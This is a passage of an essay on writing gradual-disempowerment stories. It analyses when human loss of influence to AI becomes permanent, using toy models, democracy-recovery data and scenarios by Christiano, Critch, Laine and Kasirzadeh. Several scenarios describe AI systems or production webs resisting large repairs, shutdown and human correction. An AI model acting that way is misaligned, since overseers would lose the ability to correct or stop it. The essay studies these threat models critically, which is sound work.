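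Clarke calls these precedents far from decisive and suggests searching for cases where the mechanisms did not lead to lock-in. Such a search matters because all three of Clarke's examples ended in lock-in, so they show that it can happen but not how often it does.

### Losing the means to respond

*Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* (Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) describes a pattern that many of these mechanisms share. In a disempowerment spiral, a threat weakens someone's capacity to respond to it, which makes further weakening harder to prevent. For example, a criminal gang that intimidates witnesses and bribes police becomes harder to prosecute, and can then intimidate and bribe more people. Similarly, HIV destroys the immune system that would fight it.

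They divide the capacity to respond into reasoning (noticing the problem and working out what to do), implementation (doing it) and, for groups, coordination. In a story about AI, any of these could be damaged. People may get their news from systems that hide the problem, or lack the staff to replace an AI tax office, or distrust one another too much to act together.

The critical threshold in *Disempowerment spirals* usually comes well before the victim is helpless. A toy model with invented numbers shows why. Let *T* be the size of the threat, from 0 to 100, and let people's remaining capacity be 100 − *T*. Each year the threat grows by 30% of its size, while people, doing the best they can, push it back by 20% of their remaining capacity. The yearly change is then

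0.3*T* − 0.2(100 − *T*) = 0.5*T* − 20,

which is zero when *T* is 40. Below 40 the threat shrinks, and above 40 it grows.

People at the threshold still have 60% of their capacity. If the threat starts at 38, they eliminate it in the eighth year, and if it starts at 42, they have no capacity left by the ninth. But in the first year the threat only falls from 38 to 37 or rises from 42 to 43, so someone watching would see little sign that one society was recovering and the other was lost.

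Outside help can raise the threshold, for example from 40 to 50 if an ally removes another 5 points of threat each year. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt allow for this when they say that recovery may become impossible "at least without outside intervention". A city can ask its national government for help, and a country can ask other countries, but if the loss is worldwide, there is no one outside to ask.

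They offer the spiral partly as an answer to people who ask why anyone would let things get so bad. They think most existential risk is somewhat like this, but admit that they have no tight argument for it. The model also has an obvious weakness. It assumes that capacity only falls as the threat grows, but a frightened society may put far more effort into its response.

### Unable or unwilling

People may keep the means to regain influence but not use them. Some writers on AI distinguish a hard point of no return, when AI systems can prevent people from switching them off, from a soft one, when people no longer want to switch them off, perhaps because their economy, army or romantic relationships depend on them. One essayist who drew this distinction in 2025 thought the soft point would be about as difficult to recover from as the hard one and would quite likely come first.

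In the discussion, one reader suggested that the soft point had clearly already passed. Another brought up GPT-4o, a chatbot model that OpenAI withdrew when it released GPT-5 and then brought back for paying customers because people liked it. The episode shows that users' attachment can undo a shutdown. But OpenAI could still switch the model off, and it changed its mind because of what its customers wanted, so humans were still exercising influence. The same reader placed the real point of no return at the moment when even elites can no longer find out that an AI is misaligned, or can no longer act on what they find.

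Another objection was that political will comes and goes. If AI ruined the labour market, voters might elect a government that opposed it, whatever they had thought a few years before. The essayist answered that the soft point of no return comes later, when AI interests have captured institutions so thoroughly that no independent will to govern is left.

If a group passes the point of no return only when even its best effort could not regain its lost influence, then an electorate that could take back its decisions from AI but declines to try has not passed it. Campaigners who cannot persuade that electorate may still have passed theirs. A story about such a world should show that people chose not to regain their influence, and that their children could choose differently.

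Unwillingness should also count against the electorate in two cases. In the first, AI systems shape what people read and hear so completely that people could not find out what they had lost even if they tried, so recovery is no longer an option they could find. In the second, switching off the AI systems would cause mass starvation. People who refuse for that reason are unwilling only in a weak sense, because they have no way of recovering that they could survive.

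GideonF (2025), in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, adds that people could permanently lose influence even while they can shut the systems down. One reason is competition. Each country might be able to switch off its AI but expect its rivals to overtake it if it did so alone. The rivals could overcome this obstacle together if they could reach and enforce an agreement, so a writer should explain why they can't.

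### The case that people would fight back

Jedlička (2026) makes the best opposing argument in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objecting that the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues contain only positive feedback, in which each loss makes the next more likely. Societies also produce negative feedback, in which a change provokes a reaction that slows or reverses it. Without negative feedback, people in these stories become onlookers while technology determines what happens to them.

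Jedlička expects conflict instead. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Resistance to AI has already included hunger strikes, attempts to sabotage training data, and the 2023 contract dispute in which Hollywood writers demanded rules on the use of AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising than the machine-breakers were. As AI spreads, people whose income depends on it and people it has excluded could form opposing blocs.

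People also react to what they expect. If bank customers believe their bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it fails. Expectations can also prevent an outcome, as when people who fear losing control to AI organise early enough to keep it. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for the point at which such expectations become powerful enough to redirect the development of AI, possibly before the AI people fear exists. On this view, a widely read story about gradual failure could help prevent the failure it describes.

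Countries will also differ. Kulveit and colleagues describe a disempowerment that would be "global and permanent", whereas Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds. The European Union has a tradition of regulating markets and protecting workers, the Communist Party tightly controls China's economy, and the United States has mostly relied on voluntary rules.

Whether the loss is permanent could depend heavily on differences between countries. If ten countries each have a 5% chance of recovery and their fates are independent, the chance that at least one recovers is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. That chance is lower if all ten rely on the same AI suppliers or face the same competitive pressure, because they will then tend to succeed or fail together. Kulveit and colleagues worry about competitive pressure because, if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their people's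 influence, the most powerful economies may be the ones whose people have lost the most influence. A single free country might then survive but be unable to help any others.

Jedlička's charge that the scenarios contain only reinforcing feedback is a little too strong. Kasirzadeh's path includes partial recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss attempts by one part of society to correct another, although they mostly explain how such attempts could backfire. But neither account describes a serious political fight over AI, with organised groups on both sides and an uncertain result.

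Resistance may still fail to regain lost influence. Jedlička says that the machine-breakers often had little lasting direct effect, and that a government that suppresses an uprising may come out stronger and set a society's path permanently. The paper does not claim that resistance will succeed, and it accepts that people could lose control of AI permanently. It also warns against survivorship bias, the mistake of trusting that societies will always correct themselves because the ones we can study mostly did. The critique therefore shows that a story in which nobody resists is implausible, but not whether resistance would work. The history of failing democracies gives some evidence on that question.

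### How often democracies recover

In political science, autocratization is a process in which a country becomes significantly less democratic. A democracy breaks down if the process turns it into an autocracy. *When autocratization is reversed* (Nord et al., 2025) defines a U-turn as an episode in which autocratization is closely followed by, and linked to, a return towards democracy. These cases resemble gradual-failure stories in that elected leaders often dismantle democracy slowly and with an appearance of legality.

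*U-turns – The Hope for Democratic Resilience* (Marina Nord and Staffan Lindberg, 2025) is a policy brief for V-Dem, a University of Gothenburg project that measures democracy worldwide. It reports that autocratization began in a democracy 99 times between 1900 and 2023. The democracy broke down in about 80% of those cases, and in 41 of the 49 episodes since 1994 whose outcome is known. But since 1994, a U-turn has restored democracy after 54% of breakdowns.

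In democracies that recovered, people halted the decline within about four years of its start on average and reversed it within about six. With the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy has made a U-turn back to its earlier level after more than ten years of decline, and Nord and Lindberg conclude that reversal is close to impossible after that point.

That ten-year limit is weak evidence that gradual losses become permanent. It concerns the length of the decline, and a U-turn by definition follows its decline closely. A country can still return to democracy much later by another route, as Chile did after 17 years of dictatorship. Slow declines may also be harder to reverse than fast ones from the start, in which case acting in year nine instead of year eleven would make little difference.

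The recoveries may also be weaker than they look. Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, looked only at countries that went from democracy to authoritarian rule and back. They called a recovery enduring if the country kept its restored level of democracy for at least five years. About 82% of recoveries before 1994 were enduring, but nearly 90% of those since then have not been. The only exceptions, Mali and Malawi, were no longer democracies by the sixth year.

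Bianchi and colleagues give several reasons. Autocrats leave loyal judges and officials behind, as in Poland, where the Constitutional Tribunal obstructed the reforms of the government elected in 2023. Their successors may also prefer to keep the powers they inherit. Zambia's president, who had been jailed under his predecessor, made some early reforms and then became intolerant of critics himself. Polarisation and cross-border propaganda have also made conditions worse everywhere. Bianchi and colleagues add that in 36 of the 68 U-turns between 1900 and 2022, the country was undemocratic both before and after, so U-turns in general are poor evidence that democracy recovers.

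Multiplying 54% by about 10% suggests that only one breakdown in twenty since 1994 has led to a recovery that lasted five years. This estimate is very rough because the two research groups count cases differently. It also doesn't show how many of the losses were permanent, since a country that recovers, relapses and recovers again has an unstable democracy, but its people have clearly not passed a point of no return. The 54% is suitable if recovery means a return to democracy, but the figure should be much lower if that return must be secure. Both figures reflect what people did, so they probably understate what people could have achieved at their best.

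### Why AI might break the comparison

People reversed these declines using methods that depend on other people. Nord and Lindberg found that independent courts, fair elections, broad opposition coalitions, mass protest and pressure from abroad helped in various combinations. Judges must be willing to rule against a government, and officials must count votes honestly. Mass protest threatens a ruler partly because soldiers may refuse to fire on the protesters. If AI systems did the work of judges, officials and soldiers, each of these methods would lose some or all of its force.

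Opposition parties fighting autocratization also usually know whom they have to defeat, and they can unite to vote a president out. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, companies, ministries and customers each hand over a little more to AI because it suits them, and replacing any one leader would change little. Foreign governments helped in many U-turns, but a loss that affected every country at once would leave no outsiders to help.

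Historical rates of recovering lost influence become less useful as AI takes over more of a country's public administration. When AI has taken over a tenth of it, strikes and elections still work roughly as they always have, and a forecaster can reasonably start from those rates. At nine tenths, the rates are almost irrelevant. Somewhere in between, the forecaster has to stop relying on them and work out how the people in that particular country could regain influence.

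AI might also make recovery easier in some ways. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that represent people's interests and forecasting tools that help people act earlier. An opposition with such tools could organise faster than any on record. But its opponents would also have AI, probably with more computing power, so it is hard to say which side would gain.

### A recovery test

To decide whether a loss is permanent, a writer can ask who would act, with what leverage, against whom and how soon. The answers need to be specific. For example, the actor should be a body that can call a meeting, such as a parliament, a union or an alliance of six governments, rather than "humanity".

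Leverage is whatever the group can withhold, take or switch off. To test it, the writer can imagine that the group's members suddenly stop cooperating, then list what would stop working and for how long. The right to vote counts as leverage only if someone will carry out the result. The group's opponents include people who benefit from the existing arrangement as well as any AI that resists. If there are no opponents, the writer should reconsider whether the loss is permanent or just hard to undo.

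Testing whether a group could regain its influence in time requires estimating how long the recovery would take and how long the group's leverage will last. For example, a country might hand its tax collection, benefit payments and police dispatch to AI systems run by three companies.

| Question | 2035 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Who would act? | Parliament and the public-sector unions | Parliament, since the unions have almost no members left |
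| With what leverage? | New laws, and a strike that would stop tax collection within days | New laws, which the companies' systems would have to carry out |
| Against whom? | Three companies that would lose their contracts | The companies, and the 60% of households that live on the payments |
| How soon? | Two years to bring the work back, and about six before most experienced staff retire | Eight years to retrain staff, in a country that can survive a few weeks without payments |

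In 2035 parliament could still regain its influence through a hard political fight. By 2050 recovery would depend on the companies continuing the payments for eight years while parliament trains their replacements. They might do so if a court or a foreign government could force them to, but that would be another source of leverage, which belongs in the table.

The writer can also use the answers to roughly estimate the chance of regaining influence. Suppose parliament has a 50% chance of agreeing on a plan in time, a 40% chance of then having enough leverage, and a 50% chance of then overcoming the opposition. The plan has a 10% chance of success. If a separate plan led by a neighbouring country also has a 10% chance, and the two are independent and can go ahead together, the chance that at least one succeeds is 19%. Pursuing both is itself a plan, so people's best chance is at least 19%,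 and it is higher if the writer has overlooked other workable routes.

The story's writer is badly placed to run the test alone. A writer who needs the loss to be permanent for the ending will tend to stop looking for ways to regain influence after closing off the obvious ones. Someone who is trying to win, such as a union organiser, a judge or an army officer, may well find another.

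## Placing the loss inside the story

Even a writer who knows exactly why people can't recover has to place the loss somewhere in the story. Takeover stories use a coup or a bioweapon for this. Several well-known gradual-failure stories have no final shock, yet by the end people have permanently lost their influence. These stories mark the point of no return in various other ways, sometimes with only an adverb.

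### Christiano's adverbs

Clarke drew up five lock-in mechanisms to explain Part I of Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), which leaves them mostly unstated. Christiano starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep whichever works. This trial and error doesn't work for helping Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether the help was any good. Machine learning is very good at trial and error, so it favours goals that are easy to measure.

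Society therefore guides its decisions by proxies, such as using profit to measure what a company does for its customers. Each proxy is reasonable at first but later gives a false picture of what it was meant to measure. Investors, for example, at first use their profits to affect the world, but end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into believing they have done so. Christiano marks this change with the word "eventually" for each of his four proxies.

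"For a while" people notice the problems, improve the proxies and ban particular abuses. Then the system becomes too complex for human reasoning to repair, so the repairs also come to rely on trial and error, guided by an easily measured target of their own. Eventually, millions of systems pursuing simple goals oppose any large repair. Human control over the levers of power "gradually" weakens, and "we ultimately lose any real ability to influence our society's trajectory".

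Part I uses the word "eventually" six times. The nearest thing to a threshold comes just after "for a while", when people can no longer judge whether a repair has worked. Until then, a bad proxy is an ordinary policy failure. Afterwards, people need the systems' help to correct the systems. This is a real change in their means of recovery, and Christiano gives a reason for it. But it doesn't make recovery impossible, since people may still get the help they need and may still overcome opposition. Part I describes the systems opposing large repairs, but only the word "ultimately" connects that opposition to people's defeat.

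In the story, one attempt at correction visibly fails when some states "really put on the brakes" and rapidly fall behind, economically and militarily. No group of large states tries to slow down together.

In a 2021 interview with the AI safety podcast AXRP, Christiano explained more fully why people couldn't undo the loss. He argued that once people have made some collective system much more powerful than themselves, they have no other options, the system could clearly stop them, and almost all the "people" doing anything in the world don't want the changes rolled back. (The quotation marks are his, presumably because most of those doing things would by then be AIs.) A writer could build scenes out of any of these reasons.

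### The production web

In Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), humanity dies out because of AI, but no single person or machine is the cause. In its first slow story, companies buy management software that reads their cash flows and messages and recommends decisions. Managers find that it can do nearly all their work, and firms that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies, in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, start trading with one another and with new factories whose robots can build almost anything. Together they form a "production web" that can run without outside input. Human workers leave with generous retirement packages, and everyone else enjoys cheap goods.

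The companies switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow, so auditors lose the paper trail. Courts can't help either, because competition law is based on harm to consumers and the goods are cheap and plentiful. Even board members can't tell whether the companies are serving humanity or merely appeasing it. People eventually realise that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival, "but by then" the facilities are so pervasive, well-defended and bound up with basic needs that nobody can stop them. The web uses up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until humans can no longer survive.

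"By then" has the same function as Christiano's "ultimately" but works better because it comes with reasons. It places the loss before people realise what has happened, but that could be a month before or twenty years before.

Critch tells the story again with engineers automated before managers, and once more with banks that automate themselves in order to keep up. The outcome is the same each time, because competitive pressure pushes the world there whoever takes each step. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process and compares it to a group walking to a restaurant. If someone distracts one walker, the others keep going and the stray catches up. A story of this kind can't locate its loss in one company's mistake, since another company would have made it. A failed attempt at correction also has to involve more than one stray walker before it proves much. (Critch adds that turning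 the whole group around is sometimes easier than keeping one person back.)

The version with the automated banks is the only one in which anyone seriously considers a shutdown. Some people appeal to governments for one, but the governments find no way to do it short of civil war against the companies and everyone who depends on them, so they don't. That war would be terrible but possible, and the governments might win it, so it is the last action that could have worked. The loss comes some time between their decision not to fight and the day when the web's defences are too strong for any army.

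*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a classification of large-scale risks from AI, retells the story with a narrator who announces the turning point. The world reaches "an inflection point that is difficult for the characters in it to perceive", the web slowly becomes harmful, and eventually the change is "irreversible". Yet at the end humanity still has to decide when and how to physically stop the web. In the best case it succeeds, but this causes decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine. In the worst case there is war, or people die before they can organise a defence.

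If people can still shut the web down, they haven't passed the point of no return, however much harm the shutdown would do. "Irreversible" might mean only that nobody can bring back the helpful web of the early years. Critch and Russell's version states more clearly than any of the other stories that a loss is permanent, but it gives less reason to believe this than the other production web stories do.

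### Is a closed loop a threshold?

The moment when the production web stops needing people looks like a threshold. Critch and Russell compare it to a colony becoming independent enough to revolt against its home country. People could slow the web by refusing to work for it or supply it, but only while it still needed them.

Suppose the web's plants run themselves but wear out at 10% a year, and people still make some of the replacement parts. Let *r* be the share of its plant that the web could replace each year without people's help. If people stopped helping, the web's size would change by *r* − 10% a year, so the loop closes when *r* reaches 10%. If *r* is 2%, the web shrinks by 8% a year and halves in a little over eight years. If *r* is 8%, it halves in 34 years. If *r* is 12%, it grows.

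That threshold is sharp, but people may lose their leverage long before the web crosses it, because they also need the web. If they can live for only two years without its food and power, then even at an *r* of 2% the web will have lost only about 15% of its plant by the time they have to give in. If they have kept enough farms and power stations of their own to last twenty years, they can wait until the web is down to a fifth of its size. In Critch and Russell's example of this other dependency, some ants that feed on acacia trees eventually lose the ability to digest anything else and end up protecting the trees.

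Closing the loop isn't enough for a permanent loss either, because it ends only the leverage that people have from being needed. A fully automated company can still obey its shareholders, and a government can still send in troops. The permanent loss in Critch's story therefore also depends on objectives hidden in networks of parameters, where nobody can read them, and on facilities that nobody can storm.

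It also needn't stay hidden. Critch and Russell want an institution to assess whether humanity can still shut down or redirect what they call the algorithmic economy, and to watch for self-contained production webs. In a story with such an institution, someone would estimate *r* every year. A writer who wants the loop to close unseen should explain why no one is tracking *r*.

### A decline with dates

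Rudolf Laine's *A history of the future, 2025-2040* (2025) is far longer than these stories and gives a year for almost everything. It is also unusual in that people learn to control the AIs' goals in time. They lose their influence even though the AIs do as they are told.

People resist the loss. In 2028 the European Union requires human involvement in many company and government tasks, and Democrats in the United States campaign for similar laws. The employees these laws keep in place hold meetings, spend a few hours rubber-stamping AI decisions and scroll on their phones, and executives admit off the record that nobody is really in the loop. Firms with human staff have to compete against firms without any, some of which move to countries with looser rules. By 2036 practically everyone in the EU lives on some kind of state payment, through a patronage network that humans couldn't understand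 without AI. India, Bangladesh and Brazil ban robots and neural networks altogether. Elsewhere the robot workforce grows from the equivalent of 1 billion people in 2035 to 4.5 trillion in 2040.

Laine's scenario is a good answer to Jedlička's complaint that gradual scenarios lack serious opposition. In particular, people adopt the European laws as a correction, keep them in force for years and watch them become meaningless.

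Laine never names the year of the loss, but a reader can estimate it from the dated episodes. In 2036 atrocities in Venezuela outrage the American public, and the president overthrows the regime at the press of a button. American voters can evidently still influence their government, at least in foreign affairs. In 2037 the United States and China launch weapons at each other's factories on Mars, and AI diplomats settle the conflict by dividing up the solar system while the weapons are still accelerating. After 2040 humans "make almost no meaningful decisions about the trajectory of the world". For Americans, then, the loss happens mostly within about four years. In many poorer countries it happens earlier, when cheap military drones and surveillance remove the threat of revolt.

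The case that the loss is permanent is weaker than the case that it happened. Laine writes that AI bureaucracies hold some human societies in place and "likely couldn't be dismantled even if the humans tried", but nobody in the story tries. The people who own the machines on paper see their wealth growing, so they have no reason to stop, and they no longer understand what they own. They keep formal authority without effective influence, which Sienicki and Sienicki count as permanent disempowerment only if the means of restoring that influence are also gone. One reader of Laine's story asked why people would need to understand their world if their AIs were fully helpful. This is a good question because an obedient AI could explain the situation to its owner and then carry out an order to change it.

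Laine's answer is competition. Elites who don't want to compete become irrelevant, and neither superpower can risk letting the other get ahead. The 2037 agreement makes this less convincing, because if the two powers can agree to divide the planets while weapons are already in flight, they might also be able to agree to slow down the factories. A scene in which they try and fail to agree on a slowdown would support the ending better than the remark about bureaucracies does.

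A shorter piece, *nice ish smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, argues that a similar decline is likely instead of narrating one. It assumes partly aligned AI, an Earth set aside as a protected zone and something like property rights, but still guesses, with moderate confidence, that ordinary humans will die out within a few decades. The AIs do business through a coordination system that people are too slow to use. In such a world, the last chance to protect people might be the agreement that sets up the zone, because they can't take part in any later one. The point of no return would then come when that agreement is signed, and people would probably celebrate it.

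### The stories compared

| Story | Whose influence is lost | Last action shown that could have worked | Why later action fails | Date of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, Part I | Humanity's | Improving the proxies and banning particular abuses | People can't judge repairs, the systems oppose large ones, and states that brake alone fall behind | Absent |
| Critch, managers or engineers first | Humanity's | None, though governments try to audit the companies | The web is well-defended and meets people's basic needs | Implied: before people realise |
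| Critch, automated banks | Humanity's | A shutdown by civil war, which governments decline | As above | Implied: after governments decline |
| Critch and Russell | Humanity's | A shutdown, even at the end | People may not agree on a shutdown in time, or may lose a war | Announced without a year, then put in doubt by the ending |
| Laine | Most people's, then that of the owners | For Americans, government action under public pressure, as late as 2036 | Competition, and owners who neither understand the machines nor wish to stop them | Implied: about 2036 to 2040 for Americans |

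The column on dates has no year that a writer states outright. The column on last actions is more worrying. In two of the five rows, the action is a shutdown that was still possible after the narrator had begun to describe the situation as out of hand, and a third row has no action to list. A reader who can't find the last effective action can't tell whether the characters ran out of options or the writer stopped giving them any.

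### Evidence and assertion

Changing an adverb can present a loss as permanent without explaining why it is. To check whether a story gives a reason, a reader can replace "ultimately" with "for forty years" and see whether anything else would have to change. In Christiano's Part I, the sentence about systems opposing large repairs might have to change, but in many stories nothing would.

Verbs can hide the same gap. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), set around 2049, describes institutions that treat human deliberation as a wasteful delay and hand more and more decisions to AI. As a result, human capacity atrophies until people cannot contest decisions, which "locks human disempowerment into irreversibility". The step from atrophied capacity to the impossibility of contesting decisions is doubtful, because people can relearn lost skills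 unless someone prevents it, and nobody in this account would.

Jedlička notes that Krook uses an adjective to mark the loss as permanent, predicting a "slow and irrevocable decline" of human autonomy in which people never challenge the AI systems. If nobody tries to reverse the decline, "irrevocable" is only Krook's opinion of it.

A narrator who looks back gives better evidence, but how much better depends on how long after the events they are writing. In February 2026 the chief executive of Citrini, an American investment research company, and the entrepreneur Alap Shah published a scenario in the form of a memo dated June 2028. In the scenario, layoffs begin in 2026, when companies start giving tasks to AI agents without human oversight (bb.lv, *The End of the World by AI?*, 2026). The American economy is in recession by mid-2027, and unemployment passes 10% by 2028 (Euronews, 2026).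 Someone writing in June 2028 could describe all of this accurately without knowing whether the damage was permanent.

A narrator in the year 2300 could report that people had not recovered in 250 years. That would be decent evidence that they weren't going to, though it wouldn't show whether they had tried. Christiano ends Part I from about this distance, with humanity spread through the stars and our current values just one force among many. (He later called that sentence the "worst offender" in making the decline seem slower than he expected.)

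Writers often combine the backward look with a late discovery, as Critch does. The essay *gradual disempowerment at the scale of one user*, about one person's reliance on AI advice, gives a small example: "You find out late that you stopped". A late discovery shows when people learned of a loss, which they may still be able to reverse. The essay gives about an 80% chance that successful delegation encourages more delegation, but only about a 40% chance that this adds up to meaningful long-term disempowerment.

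If the machines stop needing something from people, people can no longer gain anything by withholding it, which helps explain why the loss is permanent. The explanation is incomplete unless the story also shows what the machines still need from people, how long people could do without the machines, and why nobody uses force.

A failed correction can give the strongest evidence, but much depends on how serious the attempt was. A character might think recovery equally likely to be practically impossible, with a 1% chance of success per attempt, or difficult but possible, with a 40% chance per serious attempt. After one serious attempt fails, the character should put the probability that recovery is practically impossible at 62%, and after three at 82%. If the attempts are half-hearted, with a 5% chance of success even where recovery is possible, one failure raises the probability only from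 50% to 51%, and three raise it to 53%. Most corrections in gradual-failure stories are half-hearted, such as an audit that finds nothing or a reform movement mentioned in a single sentence.

Readers can't learn from failed attempts the way the character can, because the writer decides which attempts fail. Even ten failures in a row prove nothing about the real world. But readers can test the reason for a failure against the world they know. A good reason should also explain why a better-prepared attempt would fail, and it should apply more strongly as time passes.

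### Rewriting "by then"

A writer could turn Critch's sentence about facilities that nobody can stop into a series of events. In the invented version below, the companies never disobey an order.

> In 2034 nine governments ordered the web's water and power companies to run for a month under human control. This took six weeks to arrange and doubled everyone's bills, but it worked. In 2041, with the reservoirs falling, the governments gave the order again. The companies complied, but the last experienced operators had retired, and on the ninth day the taps ran dry in four capitals. The governments gave the plants back, spent three years training 60,000 operators, and tried once more in 2045. By then the web was rebuilding its plants every eight months, and the machines the operators had learned to run no longer existed. A minister proposed going back to the old designs, but nobody made the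 parts. The water was off for three weeks, and at the next elections every government that had signed the order lost office.

The success in 2034 matters as much as the failures, since it shows that people could still take the plants back. The failure in 2041 would prove little by itself, because any reader will think that retraining might fix the problem. By 2045 the governments have retrained people, but they still fail because the plants change faster than people can learn to run them. That gap will be wider in 2050. A reader can therefore place the loss between 2034 and 2045 without the narrator calling anything irreversible.

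The nine governments could still build simple waterworks of their own, outside the web, over ten years. They could also use obedient AI to run the plants, if they had AI that the web's companies didn't supply. If the writer can't say why these plans would fail, the story hasn't reached the point of no return, and a character should try them.

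## Choosing an ending

After the characters run out of remedies, the writer still has to choose where to end the story. Readers use the last scene to work out when the loss became permanent, so two stories that are identical until the final page can lead readers to dates decades apart.

### Five ways to stop

The mildest ending is quiet irrelevance, in which people are alive and perhaps comfortable but no longer affect where their society is going. Part I of Christiano's *What failure looks like* ends this way, after machines pursue whatever is easy to measure. A commenter named Zvi asked under the post whether it described a future AI catastrophe or just current events. The question is fair because this kind of ending shows how little influence people have when the story stops, but not their chance of regaining it. Jedlička notes that Kulveit and colleagues have a harsher version, which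 likens people to cattle on an industrial farm. The comparison makes the loss feel permanent, but people, unlike cattle, can form a political party until something prevents it.

A jump to the far future makes permanence more believable. Kulveit and colleagues mention Bostrom's "Disneyland with no children", a civilisation that keeps growing after it has optimised away human consciousness, so nobody is left to recover anything. But if people can still act in a scene set in 2040 and the next is set in 2300, readers know only that the loss happened sometime in those 260 years. They will probably also imagine a slow decline, even if the writer didn't intend one.

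A trigger event has the opposite fault, because it gives readers an exact date that may be wrong. They will tend to date the loss to the day of the blackout or the crash, even if recovery had already been impossible for twenty years.

A die-off or a late takeover shows that the loss is permanent, but it could have become permanent at any time before then. Chin defines gradual loss of control as ending in a critical event that triggers catastrophe, yet the chain of causes Chin gives, in which people lose their jobs and then can't afford to live, contains no such event. Somebody could interrupt that chain by paying them, and Chin places much of the risk management at this late stage, including making sure that people's needs are met. A writer who ends with starvation therefore has to show when it became impossible to pay people, which could be long before anyone goes hungry.

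The writer can also leave the outcome open. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* describes a world with far more advanced AI than today's, and its answer to what comes after that is "We do not know." The paper isn't a catastrophe story, but one could end the same way if its writer gave up the claim that the loss is permanent. Jedlička expects AI futures to branch and sometimes reverse, which suggests that the writer can check any ending by drafting a continuation in which people recover. If the recovery is believable without extraordinary luck, the story stopped before the point of no return.

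### Kasirzadeh's perfect storm

Under Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, small harms build up until a trigger brings collapse. She illustrates it with a scenario called the perfect storm MISTER, named after manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, trust erosion, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. The final version is set in 2040, and another version in 2035.

In the years before the collapse, deepfakes become almost impossible to tell from real footage, and propagandists use them to sway elections and stir up unrest. Criminals break into smart mirrors and refrigerators. Networks of such devices attack power grids and communications, and each attack is a little more sophisticated. Small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Governments of every kind watch their citizens, who start to censor themselves. In several countries, people stop trusting the media and public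 institutions. AI also helps create deceptive financial products, and automated trading makes markets more volatile.

In Kasirzadeh's scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once, which Kasirzadeh calls "the tipping point". Billions of people lose power, markets crash and riots break out. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to restore order. AI systems fail in hospitals and communication networks, governments are too busy at home to coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

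This story was meant to do without a decisive event, but the attack serves as one, since most readers who had to date the catastrophe would choose the day of the attack.

Kasirzadeh's theory offers a defence, which is that the accumulated weakness explains the collapse, because once society is fragile enough, "a modest perturbation" can start the cascade. Safety engineers reason similarly. If a spark burns down a warehouse full of leaking fuel drums, investigators will focus mainly on the drums. *Engineering a Safer World*, a 2026 essay on AI that borrows its title from a book by the safety scientist Nancy Leveson, argues that no disaster has a single root cause. Even an explosion or a crash follows failures in the systems that should have prevented it.

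A triggering event can be ignored when such events are common, because another would have come along soon. A simultaneous attack on the power grids of three continents is rare and severe. It might bring down a healthy society too, in which case the years of manipulation and surveillance explain very little of the collapse.

We can test the defence by moving the attack to 2030, when less harm has built up. The blackouts would still happen, since a grid can fail whether or not people trust their government. Markets would probably still crash and many people would still riot. Governments would still have their own emergencies. The clearest difference is that disinformation would have had less time to divide people, so they might cooperate better and restore power sooner. Kasirzadeh's account suggests that people would have had a better chance in 2030, but it doesn't establish that they would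 have survived, because it doesn't specify how long the power stays off in 2040 or how long people could have managed without it ten years earlier. For the version set in 2035, the comparison year is 2025, which readers remember, and I doubt many of them would expect a blackout across three continents that year to have been a passing difficulty.

The accumulated harms could also have contributed by giving the attacker the means to attack. Kasirzadeh presents the attack as the culmination of years of escalating cyber threats, so perhaps nobody could have carried it out in 2030. The escalation in cyber threats would then be essential to the ending, but surveillance, rights infringement and the new pathogens would have little to do with it. This explanation also assumes that AI helps attackers more than defenders. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) argues that AI will probably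 help defenders more. When code costs almost nothing to write, companies no longer have to choose between fixing bugs and adding features, and even a small business can have AI agents install patches and watch for intruders day and night. The essay concedes that attackers can still trick the AI systems themselves, but if it is right about the overall balance, the attack would have been easier in 2030 than in 2040.

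### How ordinary the trigger has to be

Some arithmetic shows when the defence works. Suppose a weakened society needs ten years to repair itself, and any shock above a certain size will destroy it before then. If such shocks arrive at random, on average once every *m* years, the chance of finishing the repairs before one hits is e^(−10/*m*).

| Average time between fatal shocks | Chance of ten years without one |
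|---|---|
| 100 years | 90% |
| 20 years | 61% |
| 10 years | 37% |
| 4 years | 8% |
| 2 years | 0.7% |

With a tolerance of 10%, this society passes its point of no return when fatal shocks begin to arrive more often than about once every 4.3 years. If an ordinary summer blackout could destroy it, and one happens every two years, people had almost no chance of repairing their society even before the blackout came, so it had already passed that point. If nothing smaller than an attack on three continents could destroy it, and such attacks happen once a century, people had a 90% chance of repairing it but were very unlucky, and the point of no return was the day of the attack.

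Kasirzadeh's theory describes the first of these societies, while her scenario looks more like the second. A writer could repair the scenario by having people survive the great attack in 2030, at terrible cost, but not a much smaller failure in 2040, which would let readers see the weakness for themselves.

Her replies to objections don't supply the missing evidence. She cites COVID-19 to show how fast a crisis now spreads, but societies recovered from that shock even though it reached almost every country. The example would support her defence if she could show that a pandemic of the same size would be fatal in 2040. She also considers the objection that nobody could track or predict how so many small disruptions add up. She answers that this complexity is an advantage because it encourages people to study how risks interact, and she calls for computer simulations to develop the hypothesis.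 Such a simulation could rerun the collapse with a smaller or earlier attack. Until somebody does this, the scenario illustrates the hypothesis but gives little evidence for it.

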